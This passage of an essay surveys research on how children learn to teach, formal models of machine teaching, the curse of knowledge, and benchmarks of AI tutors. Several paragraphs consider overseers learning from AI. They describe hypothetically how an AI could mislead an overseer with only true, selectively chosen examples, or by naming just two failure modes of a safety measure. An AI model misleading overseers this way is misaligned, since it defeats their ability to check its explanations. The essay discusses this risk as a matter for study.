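The gadget theory allows for some inheritance. Heyes and her colleagues describe a "genetic starter kit" that includes tolerance of other people, attention to them, and strong general abilities to learn and to control one's own behaviour. These help children learn language and tool use as much as they help them learn to teach. On this view, children do not inherit any specific predisposition to teach, so a child who had never been taught would either not teach or teach only in the simple ways that other animals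 do. Raising children without teaching to test this would be unethical, so the evidence has to come from how ordinary children become teachers.

### How children become teachers

Sidney Strauss, Margalit Ziv and Adi Stein did the main work on the opposite side. In *Teaching as a natural cognition and its relations to preschoolers' developing theory of mind* (2002), they argued that teaching develops without formal instruction and in a typical order, as one would expect of an inborn ability, and that it depends on theory of mind. They had young children learn a board game and then teach it to another child.

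When three-year-olds teach a game, they mostly demonstrate, move the pieces for the learner, or give short commands. By five, children explain more in words, and around five or six they become better at adapting a lesson to what the learner understands. Asked how she knows her pupil has learned the game, a typical three-year-old answers that she taught him. Four- and five-year-olds are more likely to point out that he played well, and they can infer from his mistakes what he doesn't know. The older children understand that a lesson can fail, which any teacher must understand to adjust to a learner.

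Slightly older children can also decide what is worth teaching. In *Young children consider the expected utility of others' learning to decide what to teach*, Bridgers, Jara-Ettinger and Gweon (2020) gave children aged five to seven a choice of toys to teach to someone who would have to explore the rest alone. The children tended to teach what would be hard for the learner to discover or especially rewarding to know. For example, if two toys are equally fun but one has a single obvious button and the other works only with the right combination of many, it makes sense to teach the second. The children considered this difficulty even when they had not experienced it themselves. A formal model based on the learner's rewards and effort produced similar choices.

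As children's teaching changes in these ways, they also come to understand false belief, that is, that other people can believe things that are untrue. Strauss and his colleagues take this as a sign that theory of mind makes teaching possible. Brandl, Mace and Heyes reply with experiments in which children understood what others knew but did not use that understanding. Three- to six-year-olds in the United States could say which of two puppets already knew a game, yet they were no more likely to teach the puppet that didn't. In another experiment, children of the same ages preferred to inform the person who knew more.

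Self-control may matter more for teaching than theory of mind. Davis-Unger and Carlson (2008) tested American children aged three and a half to five and a half on both theory of mind and executive function, which includes attention, working memory and the ability to hold back an impulse. Each child then taught an adult a board game. Both scores predicted how well the children taught, but executive function was the better predictor, plausibly because a teacher must resist the urge to play the game for the pupil. A brain-imaging study of British adults suggests that teaching also draws on a general ability to compare outcomes with expectations. While the adults marked a pupil's answers right or wrong, activity in one brain region tracked how far each answer departed from what the pupil should have expected. The same region tracks such differences when people learn from their own actions.

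The typical order of development also looks less universal when societies that are not industrialised are included. In rural Vanuatu, where children join in productive work from an early age, children teaching a game relied on participation and short commands until age eight. Verbal explanation became common only from nine, about four years later than in industrialised societies. Maya children, who often look after younger siblings, begin teaching by four but mostly give commands until six or seven. In the Netherlands, five-year-olds who had spent more time in nursery were better at adjusting a lesson to a toddler, possibly because they had more practice with other children.

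This evidence fits the gadget theory, but we would also expect differences in timing if children had an instinct to teach that responded to their surroundings. Brandl, Mace and Heyes concede that cultural variation alone could reflect such an instinct. They base their case on this variation together with the evidence for general abilities and the historical growth of teaching methods, from initiation rituals and craft workshops to teacher training. They acknowledge that more definitive evidence is needed and that intermediate theories deserve testing. It seems fairly certain, though, that children's verbal teaching depends heavily on experience.

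### What pupils bring to a lesson

Pupils also influence lessons, and babies apparently look for good teachers well before they can ask a question. *Who Leads and Who Follows?* describes experiments in which 12-month-olds pointed more when the adult responded with new information than when the adult only shared their interest. At 16 months, infants pointed more for adults who seemed good at naming objects than for those who seemed ignorant.

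Older children also draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues (2011) showed preschoolers a toy with several hidden functions, including a squeaker. In one condition, an adult who clearly knew the toy deliberately showed the child how to make it squeak. In the others, she interrupted the demonstration to leave, an adult who seemed not to know the toy made it squeak, or the child received the toy with no demonstration. Children given the full lesson concentrated almost entirely on the squeaker, while the others explored the toy more widely.

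It was quite reasonable for the children who had been taught to explore less, because a knowledgeable teacher who shows one function and stops has probably shown everything worth showing. Her stopping is much weaker evidence of this if she is called away or doesn't know the toy. In a second experiment, children also explored less after overhearing a lesson given to another child, but not after watching one given to an adult. Bonawitz and colleagues explain that a child can assume another child knows about as much as she does, whereas an adult might already know the toy's other functions.

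This inference makes teaching efficient, because a teacher can convey a lot with one well-chosen example. It can also mislead pupils, including overseers learning from an AI. Suppose an AI explains a proposed safety measure and describes two ways it might fail. An engineer who regards the AI as a knowledgeable teacher may infer that there are no others. If the AI chose those two only because they were easy to explain, an inference that usually helps her learn will have made her less likely to look for a more important failure.

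But pupils may not treat a machine as they would a person. Michel and Thiele describe experiments in which 12-month-olds watched either a person or a robot turn to look at an object. The person's gaze improved the infants' memory for the object, but the robot's did not. In a later experiment, a robot that made eye contact and called the infant by name helped only when it also referred to the object in words. Adults differ from one-year-olds, and a chatbot has no gaze to follow, but the results show that we can't assume pupils will respond to a machine as they do to a human teacher.

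### Speech, gesture and stone tools

Chatbots teach mostly through language, so it matters how much language adds to demonstration. Thomas Morgan and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, studied this with one of the oldest human skills, striking sharp flakes from a stone. They arranged 184 adults in chains, in which each person learned from the one before and then passed the skill on. The chains differed in what the learner had to go on:

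- **Finished tools only.** The learner examined flakes and worked out the method alone.
- **Watching.** The learner could also watch someone make flakes.
- **Basic teaching.** The teacher could also help directly, for example by adjusting the learner's grip.
- **Gesture.** The two could also communicate by gesture.
- **Speech.** They could also talk.

The researchers assessed the flakes on six measures. Watching brought no clear improvement over examining finished tools. Teaching improved performance, and speech helped most, even though toolmaking is a manual skill that one might expect people to learn by watching. A beginner may see the hammer stone come down without noticing that the angle of the blow matters, and a teacher can tell her.

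Morgan and colleagues took the result as support for the idea that early toolmaking favoured the evolution of teaching and language. But their participants were modern adults who had been talking and learning from teachers all their lives, so the experiment is better evidence of what speech does now than of how it evolved. Brandl, Mace and Heyes cite three other experiments on stone toolmaking in which speech brought no such benefit. They conclude that the abilities behind language probably evolved because they help people coordinate in many ways, rather than specifically for teaching.

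### Could a machine learn to teach from human writing?

If people learn to teach mainly from their culture, a system trained on human writing might learn it too. Brandl, Mace and Heyes do not discuss AI, but they stress that learning to teach rarely requires lessons in teaching. People can learn it by watching a teacher with another pupil. Human writing contains many examples of teachers working with pupils, along with textbooks and manuals for teachers. It is also richest in abstract verbal explanation, which an overseer needs most.

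The parallel with children is incomplete, because children also practise teaching. In one of Brandl, Mace and Heyes's examples, a child tries to involve a younger sibling in cracking nuts, and someone tells him that the sibling is too small to hold the hammer. Next time he can choose something easier. A textbook contains the explanation its author settled on, but seldom the earlier versions that confused people. A machine that learned only from finished explanations might explain fluently but be poor at noticing when a pupil was lost. It might also lack the restraint that seems to matter so much in young teachers, and give the answer when it should let the pupil try. Developers could try to supply this practice by training systems on real tutoring sessions.

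Strauss's view would not make teaching impossible for machines either. Brandl, Mace and Heyes observe that even those who consider theory of mind essential to teaching do not claim that it evolved for teaching. A machine that learned to represent people's beliefs for some other reason, such as holding a conversation, could use the same ability to teach. The experiments with children therefore give little support to the premise that teachers need an evolved ability that machines will be slow to acquire. The strongest claims about inborn preparation concern pupils, and even those are disputed.

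Learning from culture helps an AI less when it teaches new discoveries, because nobody has yet written down how people misunderstand them. An AI could use general teaching skills to explain a theorem that a machine proved last week, but it would have to work out for itself what its readers already know and where they are likely to go wrong.

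## Formal models of what a teacher has to know

Mathematical models of teaching show how much depends on what the teacher knows about the learner. In these models, the teacher knows a fact or rule but can convey it only by choosing examples for a particular learner, who draws a conclusion from them. Real lessons also include explanation, questions and encouragement, but the simplification lets researchers calculate how good a lesson is and what the teacher must know to give it.

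### Finding a cut-off on a line

Suppose a pupil has to find a cut-off on a line from 0 to 1. Every point below the cut-off is white and every point above it is black. Xiaojin Zhu's *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* compares three ways of learning where the cut-off is.

A pupil who sees random points knows only that the cut-off lies between the highest white point and the lowest black one. That gap shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of examples, so it takes about 100 examples to get within 0.01. A pupil who can ask questions asks for the colour of the middle point, then of the middle of whichever half must contain the cut-off, and so on. Each answer halves the gap, so seven answers reduce it to 1/128, which is less than 0.01. A teacher who knows the cut-off is at 0.4 needs only two examples, such as a white point at 0.395 and a black one at 0.405.

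| Accuracy wanted | Random examples | Well-chosen questions | Examples from a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 100 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.001 | about 1,000 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.000001 | about 1,000,000 | 20 | 2 |

Even a pupil who asks perfect questions has to search for the boundary, while the teacher already knows where it is. Zhu doesn't allow the teacher to just tell the pupil the number. That would work here, but a pupil can learn few skills or concepts just by hearing them stated.

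### Teaching dimension

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, measured how many examples a teacher needs in general. In their model, a concept sorts items into those that belong to it and those that don't. The pupil starts with a list of possible concepts and crosses off any that conflict with an example. To teach a concept, the teacher must show enough examples to leave it as the only one on the list. The teaching dimension of the list is the number of examples needed for the concept that is hardest to teach:

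teaching dimension = the largest value, over all concepts c on the list, of the smallest number of examples that leaves only c

For a cut-off on a line of separate points, the teaching dimension is 2. Other lists of possibilities that look just as simple can have a much higher teaching dimension. To adapt one of Goldman and Kearns's examples, suppose a doctor is learning which of 100 types of patient can safely take a drug. She knows that it is either safe for everyone or dangerous for exactly one type. If it is dangerous for type 37, one example of a type 37 patient who was harmed is enough to teach her this. But if it is safe for everyone, each patient who took it safely rules out danger only for that patient's type, so she needs an example of each of the 100 types.

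Goldman and Kearns prove that if a list is this hard to teach, removing one concept makes every other concept teachable with a single example. If the doctor had known from the start that the drug was dangerous for somebody, one example would always have been enough. The length of a lesson therefore depends on what the pupil considers possible as well as on what is true. They also suggest teaching the hard concept by first teaching a similar one and then listing the cases where the two differ. The doctor could first learn that the drug is dangerous only for type 37, and then that it is safe for type 37 too.

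This teacher has to know what the pupil might believe, but not how she chooses between the concepts still on her list, because the full lesson rules out all but one. Goldman and Kearns required this partly to prevent cheating. Otherwise a teacher and pupil could agree in advance that showing item 12 means "concept number 12", and one example would be enough to teach any concept. They also show that finding the shortest lesson is equivalent to minimum set cover, a well-known hard problem. Even a teacher who knows everything relevant may therefore be unable to work out the shortest lesson, though a computer would have an advantage over a person at this task.

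### Fitting the lesson to the pupil

A teacher who knows how the pupil learns can often do better than one who prepares for every possible pupil. In *Machine Teaching* (2015), Zhu defines machine teaching as the problem of finding the best training examples for a known learner and a known target. The learner may be a computer program or, if psychologists can describe how she learns, a person. *On a Combinatorial Problem Arising in Machine Teaching* (2024) lists both pedagogy and explainable AI among the applications. Zhu's general formula is to choose the set of examples D that makes this sum as small as possible:

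loss(what the pupil believes after seeing D) + effort(D)

The loss is the distance between the pupil's final belief and the truth. The effort is the work of producing the examples and taking them in. To calculate the loss, the teacher must know what the pupil would conclude from any set of examples, which is why Zhu calls this teacher "almost omnipotent". If the effort outweighs the benefit, it may be best not to teach at all, much as in the evolutionary model of why animals rarely teach.

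Small facts about the pupil can change the best lesson. Suppose she has trouble telling similar items apart, so that the effort of learning from two examples is c divided by the distance between them. In Zhu's model, the best distance between the examples is then c. If c is 0.1 and the cut-off is 0.4, the teacher should show points at 0.35 and 0.45, because the closer pair that suited the earlier pupil would be too hard for this one to tell apart.

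A teacher also has to consider which irrelevant features the pupil might attend to. Zhu (2012), in *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners*, discusses two experiments on how people teach a cut-off. When the items were lines that differed in only one respect, 56% of the teachers began with examples next to the boundary. When the items were things like squirrels, to be judged graspable or not, none did. A squirrel is also brown, shy and fond of nuts, and a pupil could mistake any of these for the feature that matters.

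Zhu's explanation assumes that the pupil picks at random from all the rules that fit the examples so far. If two examples are very close to the boundary, there is little room between them for rules that use the right feature, so most of the rules that fit use irrelevant features and the pupil will probably pick one of those. Examples further apart leave more rules that use the right feature, although some of these put the cut-off in the wrong place. When the boundary is at 0.5 and there are no irrelevant features, the best first two examples are right beside it. With ten irrelevant features, they are typically around 0.06 and 0.94. Later examples rule out the irrelevant features, and the teacher can then move towards the boundary. Starting with clear cases and moving to borderline ones, as many human teachers do, is therefore sensible for a pupil who doesn't yet know what to look at.

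A better-prepared teacher could avoid the problem by finding two borderline items that match in every irrelevant respect. Zhu assumes that the teacher doesn't do this, because the people in the experiments didn't, but a machine with a large stock of examples might find such a pair.

### Pupils who know that someone is teaching them

The pupils in Zhu's models treat each example as if it had turned up by chance. People usually know when someone is teaching them, and they take this into account. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe this with two rules, where d is the example, h is the concept, and ∝ means "in proportion to":

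P(teacher shows d, if h is true) ∝ P(pupil believes h, after seeing d)

P(pupil believes h, after seeing d) ∝ P(teacher shows d, if h is true) × P(pupil believes h beforehand)

The teacher tends to pick examples that will make the pupil believe the truth. The pupil estimates how likely the teacher would have been to pick this example if each concept were the true one. She then combines this with what she believed before, using Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence.

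Suppose a bag contains either only squares or both squares and circles. A pupil thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, and then she sees a square.

If the square was drawn at random, the chance of drawing a square was 1 from a bag of only squares and 1/2 from a mixed bag. Her belief in "only squares" is therefore 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3. A circle would have made her certain that the bag was mixed.

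Now suppose a teacher chose the square. A teacher with a bag of only squares must show a square. A teacher with a mixed bag knows that a square would leave the pupil with a belief of only 1/3 in the truth, while a circle would raise it to 1. He chooses in proportion to these numbers, so he shows a square with probability (1/3)/(1/3 + 1) = 1/4. A pupil who understands this assigns a probability of 1/(1 + 1/4) = 4/5 to "only squares". She learns more from the same square because she also notices that the teacher did not show a circle.

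The teacher can then take the pupil's new reasoning into account, and she can take account of that.

| How the pupil reasons | Belief in "only squares" after seeing a square |
|---|---|
| The square appeared by chance | 2/3 |
| A teacher chose it (one round) | 4/5 |
| Two rounds | 6/7 |
| Three rounds | 8/9 |

With more rounds, her belief approaches certainty. Shafto and colleagues use the values that further rounds no longer change, but they don't claim that people go through these steps in their heads. A simpler mental process could produce the same choices.

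A test of the model involved 73 students and a game about a hidden rectangle. A teacher marks points on a board as inside or outside the rectangle, and a learner guesses where it is. To be certain, a learner would need six particular points. Two are enough for a good guess if she assumes that a helpful teacher put them in opposite corners. Students playing the teacher did roughly this. After adjustment for area, 87% of their points inside the rectangle were in its corners, and 97% of those outside were close to its edge. Students who believed that a teacher had chosen their points tended to draw rectangles with the points in the corners, whereas students who had picked the points themselves did not. The model also predicts Bonawitz's finding that preschoolers explore a toy less after a full lesson.

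The pupil's shortcut is reliable only if her assumption about the teacher is correct. If the square came out of the bag by chance but she thinks someone chose it to teach her, she will be 80% sure when the evidence justifies only 67%.

Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) set a harder test for the Bayesian model in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*. They asked 151 people to teach three short bead patterns by making one necklace of ten beads in two colours. Another 295 people each saw a series of necklaces and tried to identify the patterns in them. Some necklaces came from the human teachers, some came from the model, and the rest were chosen at random from all the necklaces that contained the patterns.

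The model ranks a necklace higher when pupils can misread it in fewer ways. Suppose the two colours are written as 0 and 1, and the patterns are 000, 11 and 001. The necklace 0000000111 is also consistent with 13 wrong sets of patterns, and 0001100011 with 46, so the model ranks the first higher. People identified more patterns from the model's necklaces than from random ones, but they learned most from those made by human teachers. The task was difficult in all cases, and on average people identified about one pattern in three.

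Ham and colleagues found a likely reason for the human advantage. To teach 00, 100 and 101, people tended to make a necklace that began 00100101, with the patterns in a row from the left. The standard model doesn't account for the direction in which people read. When the researchers added a preference for this layout, the model matched the human teachers' choices better. The teachers apparently knew something about their pupils that nobody had thought to include in the model, and the researchers could add it once they noticed it.

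### When the teacher is wrong about the pupil

A teacher's wrong belief about the pupil can ruin an otherwise perfect lesson. Suppose again that the cut-off is at 0.4, and that the teacher shows a white point at 0.1 and a black point at 0.7. A pupil who guesses the midpoint will answer (0.1 + 0.7)/2 = 0.4, which is right, but one who guesses the lower point will answer 0.1, which is wrong by 0.3. The second pupil's guess would be sensible if white points were safe doses of a drug, because 0.1 would be the highest dose she had seen anyone take safely.

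Both examples were true, and both pupils drew conclusions that fit the examples. The lesson failed because the teacher had the wrong model of the learner, and he could not have discovered this from the examples.

Examples at 0.395 and 0.405 would have kept the error to 0.005 or less for both pupils. But they would fail a pupil who can't tell similar points apart, and they would be a poor start for one who might be looking at the wrong feature. Shafto and colleagues similarly warn against always choosing the example that looks best, which is ideal only if the teacher knows exactly what the pupil considers possible and how she reasons. When he might be mistaken, they recommend a more flexible choice among examples that all make the truth likely. In their model, the teacher chooses examples in proportion to how strongly each would lead the pupil to believe the truth.

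Zhu suggests another remedy in a footnote, which is to test the pupil. After showing 0.1 and 0.7, the teacher could ask where she thinks the cut-off is. If she answers 0.1, he can correct his model of how she guesses and still teach her the cut-off by showing her a white point at 0.399. Tutoring has this advantage over a textbook if the tutor asks and uses the answer.

### The curse of knowledge

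Human teachers' mistakes about their pupils tend to follow a pattern that researchers call the curse of knowledge, in which people who know something misjudge how it looks to those who don't.

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) measured the curse of knowledge with money at stake in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*. They gave 51 business students reports on eight companies and asked them to predict each company's 1980 earnings. Other students later read the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings included, and were asked to guess the first group's average prediction. Since the first group hadn't known the actual earnings, the second group's best strategy was to ignore them.

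The informed students could not do this. Camerer and colleagues describe a guess with the formula

guess = w × actual earnings + (1 − w) × the first group's prediction

where w measures the curse. It is 0 if the guesser ignores the extra information, and 1 if she assumes that everybody had it. Suppose the first group predicted $3.00 per share and the company earned $4.00. An informed student who guesses that they predicted $3.40 has a w of 0.4. The guesses were generally biased towards the actual figure, whereas students who had not seen it could guess the first group's predictions without a systematic error.

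One of the reports suggests how this happens. Diamond Shamrock's earnings rose from $3.37 per share in 1979 to $3.66 in 1980. The report mentioned that an acquisition had reduced the 1979 figure by about 30 cents and would matter less in 1980. A reader who knows the result may feel that this remark gave it away, but someone who doesn't know it has little reason to single out the remark. The author of a proof could make the same mistake by relying on a hint that seems obvious only to a person who knows where the argument is going.

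The bias persisted even though the researchers paid for accurate guesses. Telling students the right answer after each guess did not help either, though they had only eight companies to practise on. Trading in a small market cut the bias by about half, partly because the less biased students traded somewhat more often. A teacher alone with a pupil does not get this correction from other people.

The curse also affects judgments about learning. Pamela Hinds found in 1999, as the e-learning company OpenSesame recounts, that people with more experience of mobile phones were worse at predicting how long beginners would need to learn simple tasks on one, such as saving a voicemail message. They underestimated the time. Neither remembering their own first attempts nor reading a list of difficulties beginners have corrected the error.

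Experts can misjudge which material is hard, as well as how long it takes to learn. In *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers*, Nathan and Petrosino studied 48 trainee secondary school teachers. Those with more advanced mathematics were more likely to think that pupils must master equations before they can solve word problems. On this view, a pupil has to learn to solve 4x + 6 = 46 before she can work out the price of a ticket when four tickets and a $6 fee cost $46. Pupils' actual performance does not follow that order. A teacher who believes it does will start with the material that he, rather than his pupils, finds easiest.

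*The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge* (Tullis and Feder, 2023) reports four experiments in which reducing people's reliance on their own knowledge did not make their estimates of others' knowledge more accurate. Tullis and Feder conclude that experts make these errors mainly because they lack good evidence about what other people know. Hinds's result is slightly awkward for this explanation, because a list of beginners' difficulties is evidence about beginners. But a general list doesn't show how much trouble each difficulty will cause a particular person.

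People also seem to be unaware of the problem. In *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others* (Loewenstein, Moore and Weber, 2006), participants predicted how well uninformed people would perform. Most chose to hire informed advisers, although having the information can make such predictions worse. *The Curse of Expertise* (2016) reports that expertise also makes people too confident in their ability to explain things, and that they were surprised by the gaps in their understanding when they tried to give a full explanation.

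These findings weaken the argument that people have an evolved advantage over machines in teaching. Every model above requires the teacher to know what the pupil believes, and people are often bad at judging this, especially when they know the subject well. So an AI would not need a perfect model of the learner to teach as well as a human expert. But it might have a similar problem, because it knows far more than most of its pupils and learned much of it from text that experts wrote.

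### What an AI would need

In these models, a teacher needs a list of the things the pupil might believe, an estimate of how plausible she finds each one, and a rule for how she changes her mind. The teacher can then calculate which examples to choose. This information could come from an innate theory of mind, from experience or from a database, so nothing in the models requires evolution. The meerkats' rule of matching prey to the sound of begging is, in effect, a very simple model of the learner.

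The hard part is getting accurate information, and human writing supplies only some of it. It contains finished explanations and accounts of common mistakes, and it also shows how people choose examples. In *Pedagogical learning*, a 2017 paper on teaching by example, people taught rules for recognising strings of text. Their examples came in clusters, which a learning program could exploit.

People seldom write down which explanation worked for whom. A reader on a forum may reply that an answer helped, but the thread won't show what she had misunderstood, which other explanations hadn't helped her, or whether she could solve a similar problem a week later. To learn which explanations help a particular kind of pupil, an AI would need records that connect what pupils believed, what they were shown and what they could do afterwards without help. Developers can collect these records for fractions,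 because millions of children learn fractions. Researchers would need to test directly how well language models already represent what a pupil knows.

There are no such records for a new discovery. The models also all assume that the right idea is already on the pupil's list. Under Bayes' theorem, the pupil multiplies their belief in an idea by how well the idea fits each example, so a belief that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. If the truth isn't on the list, Zhu's teacher can only aim for the closest idea that is. Shafto and colleagues leave the teaching of entirely new concepts to future work, and note that even the familiar concepts they study are much simpler than those in real education.

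An overseer who has never met the central idea of an AI's proof is in this position. No choice of examples will lead her to an idea she can't yet form. The AI would first have to build the idea out of ideas she already has, so it would need to know which ones those are. It could ask her, as Zhu's footnote suggests, and this works for new material as well as old. But answering would take her time, which may be scarce if discoveries arrive quickly.

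A more accurate learner model could also make it easier for an AI to mislead people without saying anything false, which should worry overseers. Zhu points out that the "teacher" in his formula could be an attacker who wants the learner to reach a false conclusion. Suppose the cut-off is at 0.4 and the AI knows that its pupil guesses the midpoint. If it shows her a white point at 0.05 and a black one at 0.45, she will conclude that the cut-off is at 0.25, even though both examples are true.

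A pupil can protect herself by refusing to guess, but this makes lessons longer. Goldman and Kearns describe work by Jackson and Tomkins on teachers who tailor their examples to a particular pupil. To prevent cheating, Jackson and Tomkins required that no hostile teacher could get the pupil to accept a concept that conflicts with the examples. Under this rule, even a teacher who knew the pupil had to give enough examples to rule out every concept but one. An engineer who doesn't fully trust an AI faces a similar choice when it tells her that a safety measure has no exceptions. She can infer this from a few well-chosen cases or, like the doctor with 100 types of patient, insist on seeing every case in which the measure might fail.

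## Tests of AI teaching skill that involve no pupils

Trials with real pupils are slow and expensive, so researchers often test AI tutors with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with standard scoring. A typical benchmark gives a language model a problem and a pupil's mistaken attempt at it. People or other models then rate the model's reply on whether it spots the mistake, gives a hint without revealing the answer, and has a suitable tone. Such a test cannot measure learning gains because no pupils take part. Other tests measure how well language models understand learners, which is the hardest part of teaching according to the formal models of teaching.

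### One benchmark item in full

*TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,490 tutoring exchanges in six subjects at high-school level. In one, a pupil has to find the mean and standard deviation of the hours that 30 students study each week. The pupil is stuck and has sent a picture of the work so far. The model has to give a hint towards the next step without giving the full answer.

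One model's reply gives the pupil steps for finding the mean, which are to multiply the hours by the number of students in each of the five groups, add up the products and divide by 30. (With all five groups, the mean is 196/30, or about 6.5 hours.) The reply also contains a question about whether the pupil has included the 9-hour and 12-hour groups, and a formula for the variance, to use once the mean is right.

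Experts wrote a separate list of criteria for each item and gave each criterion a weight. Srinivasa and colleagues print three for this one:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| The reply reveals the final answer, 2.74 | −5 |
| The reply has a clear structure, such as headings | 1 |
| The reply explains that the square root of the variance gives the standard deviation in the original units | 5 |

Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, marks which criteria the reply meets. The score is the sum of those criteria's weights divided by the sum of all positive weights. This reply withholds the answer and gives numbered steps but never mentions the square root. On these three criteria it would score 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%. That seems harsh, because the pupil had apparently left two groups out of the mean, and a good tutor might well deal with that before explaining the last step.

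This kind of scoring favours replies that cover everything at once. Srinivasa and colleagues also tested study mode, a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI designed with teachers to encourage deeper learning. It scored 46.9%, against 55.3% for GPT-5 without it. Study mode often gave part of an answer and then asked the pupil a question, but the test ends after one reply, so it got no credit for what it would have done next. Its complete replies were also weaker, and in one case it told a pupil that a flawed solution was sound. Still, tutors lose marks on this benchmark for asking pupils questions, which they should do according to the formal models.

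Scores on *TutorBench* are low partly because Srinivasa and colleagues kept an item only if at least three of five leading models scored below 50% on it. The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.7%. In late 2026, Scale Labs' leaderboard had Muse Spark first with 68.6% and GPT-5.4 Pro second with 56.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 53.0%, slightly less than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The leaderboard includes no human tutors, so we can't tell from it whether 55% is poor by human standards. It also lacks the newest models.

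### Does skill at solving problems predict skill at tutoring?

If premise 3 is right and AI becomes good at science before it becomes good at teaching, models that are good at solving problems should often be poor tutors. In *MathTutorBench*, Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025) compared the two skills in eight models. The benchmark's seven tasks include solving a problem, locating a pupil's first mistake and writing the tutor's next reply. To score the replies, they trained a small model to compare each one with a real teacher's reply. This model scored the expert's reply higher in 84% of pairs that matched an expert teacher's reply with a novice's.

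| Model | Problems solved | Replies preferred to the teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 88% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 50% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 94% | 64% |

Expertise and teaching skill appear almost unrelated in Macina and colleagues' results, although they describe a trade-off between the two. The correlation across all eight models works out at about −0.06, or about +0.3 without Qwen2.5-Math, which its developers had specialised for solving problems. LearnLM, which Google trained for tutoring, was the best solver of the eight and one of the two best tutors.

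When the prompt listed good practices, such as asking guiding questions, the judge preferred GPT-4o's reply to the teacher's 82% of the time, up from 50%. GPT-4o could apparently write the kind of reply the judge liked but didn't do so by default.

These models are now old, but newer ones have a similar fault. Ai2's *TutorMoments* (2026) uses 462 transcripts of real one-to-one maths tutoring, in which experienced teachers marked more than 1,500 moments when the tutor had to choose between making the problem easier and pushing the pupil to think harder. A language model takes over from the tutor at one of these moments and continues for five turns, with another model playing the pupil. The test covered seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. When told only to tutor well, they tended to help too much. *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?* (Borchers and Shou,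 2025) had similarly found GPT-4o's feedback too direct. All seven models improved when the prompt explained the trade-off.

With that prompt, the models also scored higher than the human tutors in the transcripts, who pushed for harder thinking in 18% of the moments that called for it. But the teachers had looked for moments when the tutoring could have gone better, so the sample is biased against the human tutors, and Ai2 warns against concluding that AI tutors are better. The human tutors also used more varied strategies and more often let pupils work alone, a restraint that children who teach also have to learn.

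Models do much better when the test is a written exam about teaching. Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, gave 97 models questions from Chilean exams for teachers, and the best answered 89% correctly. *Measuring the Professional Educational Competence of Foundation Models* (2026) used 10,012 questions from teacher exams in the United States, China and India. It concludes that the models' remaining weakness is in making a particular subject teachable to particular learners, not in general knowledge of teaching.

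### What the raters assume

Ratings of teaching depend on the raters' idea of good teaching. *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on human ratings of tutors' replies. In one example, a pupil says that 5 times 6 is 50. The tutor replies that 5 times 10 is 50, that 5 times 6 is something else, and that the pupil should try again. This reply was rated as identifying the mistake. Raters also judged whether replies located the mistake, gave guidance without revealing the answer, and made clear what to do next. Their agreement was about 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

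More than 50 teams then built systems to predict these ratings. The best score was 71.8 out of 100 for predicting whether a reply identified the mistake, but only 58.3 for predicting whether it gave good guidance. In another part of the competition, systems had to identify which of nine tutors had written a reply, and the best scored 97.0. Software recognised a tutor's style far more reliably than helpful guidance, which is a reason for caution about benchmarks where one model grades another.

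Even perfect agreement would leave a problem. The raters in the competition preferred replies that held back the answer, and Macina and colleagues trained their judge on examples that ranked questions above solutions. This is often good advice. But if some pupils would learn more from seeing a worked solution, none of these ratings could reveal it, because everyone involved started from the same view. In *TutorBench*, the model that did the grading agreed with human experts 78% of the time, slightly more than the experts agreed with one another. That shows the model shares the experts' opinions, which may or may not match what helps pupils learn. (*StudentBench*, which also ran a trial with real students, *StudentBench* (2026), had experts compare AI tutors' lesson plans without knowing which tutor wrote them.)

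### Can models predict what people find hard?

Tests of learner modelling avoid this problem when they compare a model's predictions with what real people did. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked 21 models to estimate the difficulty of more than 4,000 exam questions. The questions came from the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge test of English reading, and the verbal and maths parts of the SAT, a US college admissions test. The researchers knew how difficult real candidates had found each question. They measured success with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model's order of difficulty matches the order in the candidates' results, and about 0 if the model is guessing.

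The average was 0.28. The table gives the results for four generations of OpenAI's models. Each figure in the last column is the mean of four estimates, one from a plain prompt and three made with the model playing a weak, average or strong student.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Correlation, plain prompt | Correlation, average of four estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73% | 0.24 | 0.33 |
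| GPT-4o | 91% | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 0.34 | 0.47 |

Li and colleagues conclude that making models larger does not reliably help them predict how difficult questions are. That is true of the strongest models they tested, but it understates how much worse the weak ones were. The correlation between how well a model answers the questions and how well it predicts their difficulty is about 0.9 across all 21 models, but only about 0.2 among the nine that answered more than 90% of the questions correctly. A model that can't follow a question has little chance of judging how hard it is, but beyond a certain point extra ability seems to add little.

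Strong models probably misjudge how hard questions are for people partly because the models themselves rarely fail. Of the third of medical questions that people found hardest, 70% were ones that more than nine in ten models got right. The stronger models also tended to underestimate difficulty, which resembles the curse of knowledge in human experts. The models' estimates agreed more with one another than with test-takers' results, so a developer who used a second model to check the first could be falsely reassured because both made the same error.

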